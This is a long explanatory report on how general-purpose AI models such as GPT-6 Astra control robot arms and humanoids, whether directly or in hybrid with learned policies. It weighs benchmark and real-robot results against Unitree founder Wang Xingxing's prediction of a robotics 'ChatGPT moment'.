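He also credits another company's model, which could hurt Unitree. 鸿辰 argues that if general-purpose models make it cheap to get any robot to work, Unitree's hardware advantage may shrink to an ordinary manufacturing margin. Wang has admitted that it isn't realistic for Unitree to build the same models as the leading AI companies. A founder interested only in promoting his shares would find it easier to praise his own AI. Self-interest may have made Wang sound more confident in November, when the shares were rising, but GPT-6 Astra better explains his shorter timeline.

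### Other people's dates

Wang He of Galbot, who expects the moment by 2028, defines it as robots doing about 70–80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. His threshold is slightly lower than Wang Xingxing's, and he sets no separate percentage for unfamiliar settings. In August the two founders disagreed, since 2028 was about the earliest date Wang Xingxing thought possible, but by November they agreed. Wang He made his estimate before GPT-6 Astra existed, which makes the agreement somewhat more meaningful, but he also runs a company that sells robots.

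Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in November that the company will begin delivering its humanoid, Optimus, around the end of 2027, possibly for rent instead of for sale. 中国基金报 reports that he expects an initial cost of about $30,000 per robot and at least a year before full mass production. Tesla's own factories will use the robots first. Tesla could meet this schedule with a robot that needs training for every job, so Musk's date offers little support for Wang's. Unitree's shares nevertheless rose more than 11% on the morning of 10 November, after his remarks, and the company's value reached 323.4 billion yuan.

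The sceptics are less willing to name a year. 斯马克开源 expects GPT-7 to improve a robot's general knowledge and task planning, but not its handling of objects, which the commentator thinks requires a new kind of data from physical contact. 鸿辰 doubts that what robots learn in simulation will carry over well enough to real machines. Zhu calls bringing robots into ordinary people's lives an enormous engineering project. If 斯马克开源 is right about contact, the release of GPT-7 will not bring the milestone much closer, and Wang's August estimate is a better guide than his October one. The slow case in the August estimate runs from 2031 to 2036, and Wang based it on an obstacle that he still described as unsolved on 30 November.

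## How a general-purpose model controls a robot

The last few millimetres that Wang describes as unsolved are a problem of fit between an AI model and the machine that carries out its output. In August he called this poor fit the biggest bottleneck in robotics, as 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026) report in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*. By September he was saying that solving it would completely solve the problem of robots, according to 每经网. That goes too far, since millimetre errors did not cause GPT-6 Astra to leave the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes. But the errors are real and have many sources at once. A self-published commentary on the August speech by 玩机手记 (2026), *王兴兴：具身智能ChatGPT时刻最快2到3年，双80%标准如何定义？*, lists camera lenses that distort, motors that respond late, friction that varies from joint to joint, and sensors that drift with temperature and wear.

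Suppose the camera system estimates an object's position 3 mm off, the robot's record of the camera's position is off by 2 mm, and the arm stops 2 mm short. The combined error is typically about 4 mm if the errors are independent, and 7 mm if they all point the same way. A gripper that opens 8 cm around a 5 cm block has 1.5 cm to spare on each side, so it will still grasp the block, but a plug with half a millimetre of clearance will not go into its socket. Gao Jiyang said in August that robots could reliably do work that needs centimetre accuracy, but that millimetre work still required a breakthrough.

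The usual remedy is to train the robot on one job until the errors no longer matter there. Wang said in March that a robot trained this way could pick up a single part almost every time, but succeeded less often when it had to assemble a joint from many small parts. He also complained that engineers train a robot to make one movement, then throw the data away and start again for the next, according to an edited transcript by 天天值得买 (2026), *王兴兴GTC最新演讲*. TrendForce's *Unitree Sees Embodied AI ‘ChatGPT Moment’ in 2–3 Years at Earliest* reports that a humanoid from the electronics company Xiaomi went from about 90% success at one factory workstation in March to about 98% in July, but that improvement may be of little use at the next workstation.

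### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

Google researchers were using language models to direct robots before ChatGPT existed. In SayCan, a system from April 2022, a language model broke a request into small steps. For a request to clean up a spill, the steps were to get a rag and go to the spill, and the model had enough general knowledge to choose a rag over a placemat. Other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into arm movements. That turned out to be the harder part, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

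The following year Google took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, the first VLA. RT-2 took in an instruction and a camera image and output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. It generalized fairly well, but its largest and best version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and needed four AI chips outside the robot. That version sent only one to three commands a second, so if a glass started to slip just after a command, the robot might not react until the glass had landed.

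Later VLAs plan many small movements at a time. Of these, researchers most often compare π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, with GPT-6 Astra. In the Galbot Team's tests (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026), π0.5 proposed 50 steps at once. But VLAs need a lot of specialized data. Wang He, Galbot's founder, said in August that they can learn only from recordings labelled with the robot's actions. Ordinary video has no such labels, so companies pay people to steer robots through the same chore repeatedly.

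In March 2026, Wang Xingxing hoped to get around this with a different kind of model, the world model, which learns from video to predict how a scene will change. He favoured world models because they could draw on the huge stock of video on the internet. By October he had changed his mind because of a general-purpose model.

GPT-6 Astra gives usable positions for a gripper without any training on the robot it controls. OpenAI had advertised the model's skill at building 3D objects on a computer, and people soon wondered whether the same spatial ability would work on a real robot arm. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the results after five attempts astonishingly good.

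Researchers had already tried to get language models to produce numerical robot commands, including for walking. Earlier general-purpose models had mostly been useful for high-level instructions that a robotics model then carried out. GPT-6 Astra could handle the lower-level control well enough to briefly top the ranking of RoboDojo, the tabletop benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams, but added that it had shocked people in the field.

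### One cycle of direct control

In direct control, the general-purpose model itself specifies the robot's movements, without a learned robot policy. It works through a harness, the software that supplies the model's observations and tools and determines which commands it may give. Take a robot arm with a camera above the table and another on its wrist, and the instruction to put a red block in a bowl. One cycle goes roughly like this:

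1. The harness sends the model the instruction, the latest images, the angles of the arm's joints and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model works out where the block is and names a target for the gripper, say 10 cm above the block with the fingers open.
3. The harness checks that the target is within the permitted limits. Ordinary software then calculates joint angles that would put the gripper there, which engineers call inverse kinematics.
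4. A motor controller drives each joint towards its angle. It pushes harder the further the joint has to go, and damps the motion so that the arm doesn't overshoot.
5. The cameras take new pictures. If the gripper is a centimetre too far to the left, the model names a corrected target and the cycle starts again.

Over several more cycles, the model lowers the gripper, closes it, lifts the block and releases it over the bowl. The model can also detect that the block has slipped out and send the gripper back for it, which a fixed sequence of movements could not do.

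The new pictures also remove much of the error that Wang worries about. When one image shows both the block and the gripper, the model doesn't need the block's exact position in the room, because it only has to close the gap it sees between them. In one test in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a single arm held a flower over a vase, but its wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a robot with two arms, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth of the vase, then put the flower in. VLAs rarely learn to do this from demonstrations, because the person steering the robot can usually look at the scene directly.

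Even without training on a new robot, the model needs a description of the robot's joint limits, camera positions and what the robot must not touch. A person usually writes this description. For the wheeled Galaxea R1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra wrote it by reading the maker's documents and checking the sensors and controllers while the robot stood still. Writing a description is far less work than collecting a thousand demonstrations, which helps explain how Unitree could try the model on "all kinds of robots" within weeks of its release.

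### Why the model names a position

The harness could instead let the model choose the joint angles directly. That sounds simpler, but it hands the model a calculation it is bad at. Imagine an arm lying flat on a table, with an upper arm and a forearm of 30 cm each. When the gripper is *r* centimetres from the shoulder, the angle *θ* by which the elbow bends away from straight follows from

cos *θ* = (*r*² − 30² − 30²) / (2 × 30 × 30).

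At 42 cm the elbow must bend by 91.1°, and at 43 cm by 88.4°. The shoulder must also turn by 1.4° to keep the gripper on the same straight line. Moving one centimetre forward therefore takes a different change in each of two joints, and a real arm usually has six or seven joints. An error of one degree at the shoulder moves a gripper 42 cm away sideways by 7 mm, which is more than enough to miss a socket.

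A short program solves these equations exactly and almost instantly. A language model can probably write the program, but it is poor at guessing the answer from a picture. It is better at judging that the gripper should be above the block and a little further to the right, which is much closer to how people describe space in text.

Timing is another weak point. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested whether models of this kind can plan a movement frame by frame. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 40% of the time when it had to give an action for every frame, and did better when it only had to give a position several frames ahead. The models also moved the gripper by similar distances whether they had few frames or many. The paper therefore suggests that the model is mostly good at choosing where to go, so it makes sense to leave the path and speed to other software.

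### Hybrid control

Hybrid control adds a learned robot policy or body controller, which the general-purpose model supervises or corrects. In the Galbot Team's version, the policy π0.5 looks at the scene and proposes 50 steps. GPT-6 Astra reviews them and either lets the robot carry out the first one to fifteen or replaces the proposal with one to five steps of its own. The robot then looks at the scene again.

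If π0.5 reached for a blue block instead of the red one next to it, for example, GPT-6 Astra could redirect the gripper and then leave the grasp to π0.5. This uses each model for what it does better. A VLA has learned from thousands of examples how a hand approaches an object, but it often misinterprets an unusual request or carries on after dropping something.

Small corrections from GPT-6 Astra helped considerably in Galbot's simulated tests. Over 50 trials on RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra supplied only 14.4% of the steps and π0.5 supplied the rest. This hybrid completed 24 of the trials, compared with 13 for direct control from the same starting positions. In a separate test with simulated five-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra supplied about 12% of the steps. Direct control did badly there, partly because closing all the fingers at once sometimes pushed the object away.

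A learned policy doesn't help when it is poorly suited to the task. On RoboLab, which consists mostly of simple tasks for one arm, π0.5 wasn't trained on the test tasks and its suggestions were often poor. Direct control completed 49 of 50 trials, and hybrid control completed 46. The difference is too small to prove that the suggestions did harm, but they clearly didn't help.

On RoboDojo, Galbot used a version of π0.5 that had been trained further on the benchmark's own tasks. This matters for Wang's prediction because a robot in an unfamiliar home would have no such policy for most of what people ask it to do. Hybrid control therefore brings back some of the retraining that people hoped general-purpose models would make unnecessary.

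### What keeps a humanoid upright

Robotics researchers like to divide control into layers, with names they borrowed from the psychology of fast and slow thinking:

| Layer | Example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| System 2, the slow reasoner | GPT-6 Astra | Understands the request, decides what to do next and checks the result |
| System 1, the learned policy | π0.5 | Turns images and an instruction into a series of movements |
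| System 0, the low-level controller | The walking software on a Unitree G1 | Turns a target position or speed into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced |

To control an arm on a table directly, a general-purpose model needs only simple motor control. If the model takes a minute to think, the arm waits. A humanoid on two legs can fall while it waits, so its low-level controller has to correct its balance many times a second, whatever the model is doing.

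GPT-6 Astra could not take over that job because of its latency, the delay between an observation and the action based on it. Galbot gave the model a similar job on a simulated obstacle course, where it had to supply a dense series of body movements for a controller to follow. It never reached the goal in five attempts. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The simulator held the robot still in mid-stride during these calls.

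The arrangement works better when the model gives only occasional commands. On a real Unitree G1, GPT-6 Astra set targets for the arm joints and sent commands to open or close the hands. For walking, it sent speeds to Unitree's own controller. There was no learned policy for the tasks between the model and the low-level controller. The robot picked up and dropped an object in two of three trials, and in three of three it turned, walked to a target and stopped. It spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, but the trials show that a model this slow can operate a humanoid. Three trials are too few to show much about reliability.

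Unitree is well placed for this layer of the work. In March Wang described a body controller Unitree had developed for kung fu routines at the Spring Festival Gala. It lets a robot stop in the middle of a sequence, stand still and then switch to another movement. Robots running older controllers, which handled only one movement each, would often fall over if interrupted. The engineers wanted this ability for choreography, but it would also let a robot wait safely while a slow reasoning model works out the next action.

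Wang He described a similar division in August, between a "brain" that decides on an intention and a "cerebellum" that turns it into smooth movement without following a recorded path. This division also fits Wang Xingxing's view that movement can run on the robot while decisions come from the cloud, so the robot should at least stay standing if the internet connection drops.

Better balance will not get a robot through the last few millimetres of a task, though. According to 胡, Wang said on 12 October that data from real robots was still crucial for the final centimetres and for raising success rates. In the same discussion, he suggested that GPT-7 might bring a breakthrough. So even he did not expect a general-purpose model to do everything alone, at least for a company that makes the robots.

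### Comparing the designs on RoboDojo

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* provides the most useful comparison of these designs. It kept the reasoner and the simulated benchmark the same and changed how the model was connected to the robot. It started with direct control, in which the model chose one gripper position per decision. Tokens are the small units of text and image data that a model processes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing it does.

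| Design | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, one gripper position at a time | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none for GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.83% | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's proposals one action at a time | 23.61% | 7.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews them four actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 |
| Direct control with in-context learning | 29.67% | 9.57 |
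| Reviewed proposals with in-context learning | 54.17% | 19.34 |
| Direct control by joint angles | 9.72% | 1.12 |
| Direct control by directions and distances | 18.06% | 1.91 |
| Direct control, always four positions at a time | 11.39% | 0.44 |
| Direct control, one to four positions as the model chooses | 20.00% | 1.15 |

Setting subgoals did not help. This approach resembles SayCan, in which a language model chooses the steps and other software moves the arm. A sensible list of steps is of little use if the arm fails at the first one and the failure goes undetected. π0.5 may also have performed poorly on subgoals that were not in its training data.

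When GPT-6 Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed actions, the success rate rose to about 25%, roughly four times what π0.5 achieved alone. The harness first converted π0.5's joint angles into gripper positions, a form GPT-6 Astra handles well. Checking four actions at a time instead of one cut the number of tokens by 63.5%, a saving too large to be chance. The success rate was also slightly higher, but that difference could be chance.

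In-context learning means learning a task from examples or notes at the time of use, without changing the model's weights. Here, GPT-6 Astra analyzed the benchmark's training demonstrations before the tests and wrote a package of notes for each task. A package typically contained instructions, reference movements, pictures of good grasps, small programs and advice on recovering from mistakes. The team then froze each package, so the model could read it during a test but not add to it.

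The notes added 14 percentage points to direct control, and reviewing proposals four at a time added 10. Together they added almost 39, much more than the sum. A plausible reason is that a reviewer that has seen the job done properly can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The combined design checked two actions at a time, so the comparison isn't exact, but that can hardly explain such a large gain.

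The model also scored higher when it commanded gripper positions (15.56%) than joint angles (9.72%), as the arm's geometry would suggest. Letting it plan one to four positions at a time raised the score further and used less than half the tokens. It could take several steps through empty space and then slow down near the object, whereas a fixed four-step plan made it continue even when the first step had gone wrong.

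If the token figures are averages per attempt, dividing them by the success rate gives a rough estimate of the tokens used per completed task. Basic direct control uses about 16 million, and letting the model choose how many positions to plan uses about 6 million. The design with the highest success rate uses about 36 million, which makes it a poor choice for a robot that has to be profitable.

These differences matter for the argument behind Wang's date because they show that part of the poor fit between models and robots is a software problem, which engineers can work on without waiting for GPT-7. With the same model and the same simulated robots, the success rate ranged from about 10% to 20% depending only on the form and number of the commands. A future model might also need less help, for example if it learned to judge joint angles properly, and the choice of harness would then matter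 less.

The 54% result deserves more caution because it depends on demonstrations of the tested tasks, both for the notes and for the version of π0.5 that the team used. Wang's 80/80 test rules out that kind of preparation. Only the designs with direct control and no notes come close to his conditions, and they reached 20% at best. RoboDojo is a difficult benchmark with tight step limits, and direct control did far better on RoboLab's simpler jobs. But even within RoboDojo, the notes helped much less when the tasks were new. GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rate on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, where it had to rely on notes from the other groups.

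## Tests in simulation

The RoboDojo scores come from a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move. A benchmark adds a list of tasks, starting positions that vary between trials, a limit on how many steps the robot may take, and a rule for success, such as that a mug must be hanging on its peg. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot succeeds within the step limit. Some benchmarks also give points for partial progress, so a robot that scores 60 points may have finished far fewer than 60% of its tasks.

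Researchers can run hundreds of simulated trials without breaking anything, and they can start two systems from exactly the same position. But the physics is only approximate, and a badly modelled hinge can make a robot look better or worse than it is. Simulators have predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not yet for long household chores, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

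Most simulators also pause while the model computes its next movements, so the success rate measures whether it can choose the right ones, regardless of how long that takes.

### What demonstrations and extra steps add

The same study ran GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks and gave it two kinds of help. As in the harness comparison, it had notes from the benchmark's training demonstrations, where there were any. On all but one benchmark, the team also let trials run for up to ten times the normal number of steps. The team did not reset the scene for the extra steps, so anything the robot had spilled or dropped stayed that way.

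The table shows ten of the benchmarks. Where the team extended trials, both GPT-6 Astra columns come from the same trials, first at the normal step limit and then at ten times that limit. The last column is the share of unfinished trials that succeeded with the extra steps.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier result | Normal limit | Ten times the limit | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
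| LIBERO-Long++ | Tabletop tasks amid clutter | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% | all |
| LIBERO-PRO | Tabletop tasks with altered scenes | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 57% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of tabletop skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% | 94% |
| SIMPLE | A humanoid picks up and carries objects | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% | about half |
| DexJoCo | Robot hands use tools and assemble parts | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% | 42% |
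| RoboDojo | Two arms do varied and precise tasks | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% | 75% |
| Bench2Dex | Two robot hands work together | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% | 48% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations) | Mostly one arm sorts and places objects | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% | 28% |
| BEHAVIOR | Complete household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tested | – |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation with several destinations | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% | 5% |

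The results on LIBERO-PRO are impressive because its altered scenes expose robots that have memorized their training. On its six shorter groups of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 1% to 38% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 99% or 100%. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra completed 786 of 800 trials at the normal limit. With scores this close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer show whether the next model is better.

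SIMPLE shows most clearly how much the demonstrations helped, because it also tested four of its tasks without them. Demonstrations raised the success rate on those four from 70.8% to 90.8%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. The notes included complete numerical recordings of the training movements, along with programs for adapting them to a new scene. These provide much more help than a written tip, and a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would rarely have them.

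Demonstrations can also lower performance. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 RoboDojo tasks and found that showing the model a single demonstration from a different layout reduced its success rate. A likely explanation is that one recording mixes the useful part of a movement with positions that are wrong for the new scene. Notes drawn from many recordings can separate the two.

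Extra steps made the largest difference on RoboDojo, where they tripled the success rate. When a grasp failed, the model could often detect this and try again, but the normal step limit had been cutting these retries short. The gain was largest on the tasks that need the most precision. Ten times the normal limit is still at most 13 minutes of robot motion, which many people would accept for a chore. The computing time is a bigger problem, and a real robot's mistakes have consequences that simulated ones don't.

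Long tasks remained difficult even with this help. GPT-6 Astra's 37% success rate on BEHAVIOR is more than twice the best earlier result, but the model still failed most trials. A robot that completed each of five independent stages 82% of the time would have the same overall success rate. On LHPR-VLN, allowing ten times as many steps turned only one in twenty failures into successes, because extra steps don't help a robot that has lost track of where it is going.

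### Why the rankings reverse

Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* compares direct control with the hybrid on two sets of ten simulated tasks. The model had no package of demonstrations in these tests. On RoboLab, direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and the hybrid in 46, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18 and two other specialized models in 18 and 17. On RoboDojo, the hybrid did clearly better, with 24 successes against 13 for direct control.

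Differences between the tasks explain part of the reversal. In most RoboLab tasks, one arm has to pick up the right object and put it in the right place, so the hard part is understanding the request. RoboDojo includes folding clothes, building towers and other tasks in which two arms have to move together. Scores within RoboDojo follow the same pattern. On its partial-credit scale, direct control scored 100 points for sorting objects and the hybrid scored 71, but for folding clothes direct control scored 40 and the hybrid 100. These scores are rough because each task had only five trials.

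π0.5's training explains the rest, since it had trained on RoboDojo's tasks but not on RoboLab's. A third benchmark, RoboCasa365, separates the two cases better, because some of its kitchen tasks were in π0.5's training and others were not:

| RoboCasa365 tasks (25 trials each) | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills in π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Multi-step tasks in π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
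| Multi-step tasks new to π0.5 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

On the new multi-step tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 25 trials and direct control in 14, a gap too large to be chance. The hybrid did worse than direct control, possibly because GPT-6 Astra used its decisions to correct poor suggestions, although chance could explain a difference of five trials. Direct control does not depend on a trained policy that may fail when the tasks change, which is a real advantage for a robot in an unfamiliar home. But it still failed 11 of those 25 trials and succeeded in only a third of all 75.

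### One model, several scores

Galbot's 98% on RoboLab is much higher than the 57.1% in the 12-benchmark study, although both results are for GPT-6 Astra without demonstrations. Luck can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for 49 successes in 50 trials starts at about 90%. Differences in the tasks and the harness are more likely causes.

*Astranomy*, an October study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at NVIDIA, supports the same conclusion. On the 120 tasks of RoboLab-120, direct control by the model succeeded 66.3% of the time, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). The rate rose to 74.8% when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept a continuous record of the task and gave the model tools. Both rates were higher than those of the specialized models in the comparison. They are also a better indication than Galbot's figures of how well the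 model handles a broad range of simple tasks.

With Codex, vague instructions worked about as well as standard ones. This is encouraging for Wang's criterion, because people at home will not phrase their requests like benchmark instructions.

RoboDojo scores vary less. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% of trials in the harness comparison and 26% in Galbot's, without demonstrations or a learned policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reported 22.5%, ahead of 40 publicly available robot policies. The same interface worked far worse with the older GPT-5.5 and with DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model. Most of the ability therefore came from the new model rather than the software around it, which supports Wang's view that one release can change what robots can do.

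NVIDIA also reported much higher success rates for a different system, ASPIRE, in which the AI writes a control program, runs it, looks for the cause of each failure, and revises the program. It keeps what works in a library of skills. NVIDIA's team put GPT-6 Astra into ASPIRE the day OpenAI released it, and overnight the success rate reached 99% on LIBERO-PRO's 80 tasks, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). The rate reached 100% on seven tasks from the Robosuite benchmark and two from BEHAVIOR-1K.

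BEHAVIOR-1K contains 1,000 household activities, so results on two selected tasks are weak evidence of performance on the rest. GPT-6 Astra's 37% on the wider BEHAVIOR benchmark is more useful. ASPIRE also improves by practising and debugging, whereas the robot Wang describes has to work in a place nobody has prepared it for. ASPIRE's results are therefore better evidence that AI can automate a robot programmer's work than that a robot can help in an unfamiliar house.

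### Fingers and legs

Robot hands are harder to control than grippers, which only open and close. Galbot built its own benchmark of ten simulated tasks for hands made by Sharpa, whose co-founder shared the stage with Wang in Shanghai. Galbot trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each task. On a scale that gives partial credit, direct control averaged 16.6 points, π0.5 alone 44.2 and the hybrid 61.6. On the mug-hanging task, they scored 4, 62 and 82.

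These scores seem to conflict with the 78.2% that GPT-6 Astra achieved on DexJoCo at the normal step limit, also with robot hands and without a learned policy. Demonstrations probably explain the difference. For DexJoCo, the model's notes contained hand positions for each phase of a movement and small programs to control the fingers. With these notes, it succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5. A general-purpose model can evidently use a complicated hand if it has examples to adapt, but it is bad at inventing the finger movements itself.

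Walking tests show a similar division. GPT-6 Astra failed five times at Galbot's obstacle course, where it had to supply 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for each half-second of movement. In the first attempt, the robot got 1.6 metres closer to the goal and fell. The next three attempts made almost no progress. For the fifth, the model had notes on its earlier failures and a sample of walking from another course, and the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. PASSAGE, a specialized motion planner, reached the goal from the same start in 13 seconds.

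The model did much better when a trained controller moved the legs and the model chose only directions, speeds and targets for the hands. On HumanoidBench, a set of 30 tasks for a simulated humanoid, this combination beat the best of three older learning methods on 13 tasks and reached the benchmark's target on six. These trials gave the model exact information about the scene that a robot in a home would have to get from its cameras.

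### Ten tasks for a simulated Unitree G1

On 25 November, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a humanoid test that uses a simulated Unitree G1. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a washing machine. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored trials per task, each with a new room, new lighting and different details, such as another melody or shelf.

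GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model that impressed Wang, succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The test also awards points for partial progress, which raised GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score to 71.

The average combines perfect results with almost complete failures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial without moving a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 trials, or 35%, on the other six tasks.

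The models did worst at ordinary housework. In 90 trials across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, whereas a piano key stays in one place and needs only a press. To load a plate, the robot has to fit it into a narrow slot at the right angle, then let go without pulling it out again.

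This test comes closer to Wang's conditions than most, since the scored rooms were new and no human had demonstrated the tasks. The model had practised the same kind of task elsewhere, but Wang's wording allows a robot to be taught to load dishwashers in general, as long as it isn't prepared for a particular home. With only ten tasks, though, the average depends heavily on which ones the company chose. Replacing the piano and abacus tasks with two more laundry tasks would probably have lowered the success rate to about 40%.

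### How the trials fail

In some failures, the model reported success. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a RoboDojo trial in which the handle of a mug overlapped with a peg in the camera image, and GPT-6 Astra treated the mug as hung. The peg was not through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In Galbot's tests with simulated hands, the model reported that an egg was upright while it lay on its side.

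Detecting a problem doesn't always help either. In a jigsaw task, the model reported that four pieces formed the required rectangle but detected that the trial had not ended. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart again. A physical check can prevent some of these errors. While folding a pair of glasses, for instance, the model lifted them slightly to test its grip, then completed the task.

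Other mistakes can't be undone. In a pouring task, the cup tipped over and the liquid ran onto the table. The model put the cup upright and went on pouring, but could no longer succeed. In an assembly task, a peg fell to the floor, and the model treated it as out of reach and parked the arms with most of its steps unused. Extra steps don't help in such cases, so a robot would have to become more careful to prevent these accidents.

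In long tasks, robots also risk undoing finished work. After storing a laptop and hanging headphones on a stand, GPT-6 Astra went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand and did not get them back on in time. In a household task, the robot was already holding a jar, but the jar tilted during the next movement and fell. On the navigation benchmark, robots that could not reach one destination sometimes lost track of the plan and wandered.

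The fourth difficulty is finger contact. Galbot placed a block securely in a simulated hand and asked GPT-6 Astra to keep turning it to follow a moving target. A policy trained only for this task stayed within about six degrees of the target 63.5% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 4.4% of the time. The model never dropped the block but turned it too slowly. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and find a new grip while the others hold on, and GPT-6 Astra mostly kept the same grip. The simulator paused for every decision, so the model's slow response time can't explain the gap.

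The "last few millimetres" that Wang calls the main unsolved problem include finger contact and, to some extent, the mug and the jigsaw. But a robot with perfect sensors and motors could still lose the plan on the way to a destination, so solving Wang's problem would not be enough for long chores.

### How close the scores come to 80%

Most of the scores above 80% depend on demonstrations, extra steps or both. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's results under direct control look like this:

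| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten tasks (Galbot) | 98% |
| RoboLab-120 (NVIDIA) | 66.3%, or 74.8% with a coding agent |
| RoboLab (12-benchmark study) | 57.1% |
| SIMPLE, four tasks | 70.8% |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks | 33.3% |
| RoboDojo, three studies | 15.6% to 26% |
| Following a described route, two benchmarks | 78% and 92% |
| Finding a type of object in a home, two benchmarks | 56% and 82% |

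The model reaches 80% on Galbot's selection of simple tabletop jobs and on two of the four navigation tests, which need no hands. On the other two it reaches 78% and 56%, and it often takes long detours when searching for something. On a broad range of simple tabletop jobs it falls 5 to 23 percentage points short of 80%, depending on the harness and the tasks. It would have to succeed at least twice as often to reach 80% on kitchen work and jobs that need two arms.

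These averages can't confirm that a robot would reach 80% in four out of five homes, but they can rule it out, because the smallest average that can pass the 80/80 test is 64%. A robot that completes 33% of its kitchen tasks fails, however its successes are spread over the kitchens. GPT-6.2 Astra, with 61% on the simulated G1, would also fail if those ten tasks were the test. NVIDIA's 74.8% could pass, but only if the failures were concentrated in a minority of settings.

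Wang's example of tidying a room resembles BEHAVIOR more closely than it resembles any of the tabletop tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 37% on BEHAVIOR, well below 64%, and would probably have done worse if it hadn't studied demonstrations first.

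## Tests on real robots: success, speed and cost

Videos of real robots had drawn attention to GPT-6 Astra before most of the simulated scores appeared. The most famous shows the Golden Gate Bridge painting, made by an SO-101 arm that sells for about $150, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) describes four attempts, each on a new sheet, while Williams counted five. After each attempt, the model reviewed the recorded images and adjusted the position and pressure of the next strokes. The first picture consisted of crooked lines, but the later ones had recognizable towers and cables.

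The video shows that a general-purpose model can correct a robot's mistakes from one attempt to the next without training on that robot. It is weak evidence of precision, because a brush stroke that lands 3 mm off still looks like part of a bridge. It also doesn't show how often such projects fail. Someone in the industry told Huxiu that most clips of GPT-6 Astra controlling robots are watchable only at 16 or even 32 times normal speed. At 32 times, a one-minute clip covers more than half an hour of work.

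In October Wang described a Unitree test that also involved painting. He said the company had not trained the model at all, yet the robot could recognize the palette, change paint and clean its brushes. That takes more planning than following an outline, and it adds a little detail to his description of the results as "actually very good". But he didn't say how many attempts the robot made, so it may have succeeded nearly every time or only once.

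### Nineteen blocks and two puzzle pieces

The independent evaluator RoboCurve began publishing trial results on 4 September, the day after GPT-6 Astra's release. It connected the model to two real robot arms with three cameras and asked it to put a red block in a bowl. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. When RoboCurve asked GPT-6 Astra to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot, it succeeded in only 2 of 20.

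Twenty trials are enough to show that the two success rates differ. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99% for the block and from 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece. Huxiu reports that in many of the failures, the gripper had already picked the piece up by its knob and carried it close to the slot. In those trials the model failed only at the last few millimetres, which fits Wang's description of the problem. When Anthropic had Claude models control a robot dog, the models similarly still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

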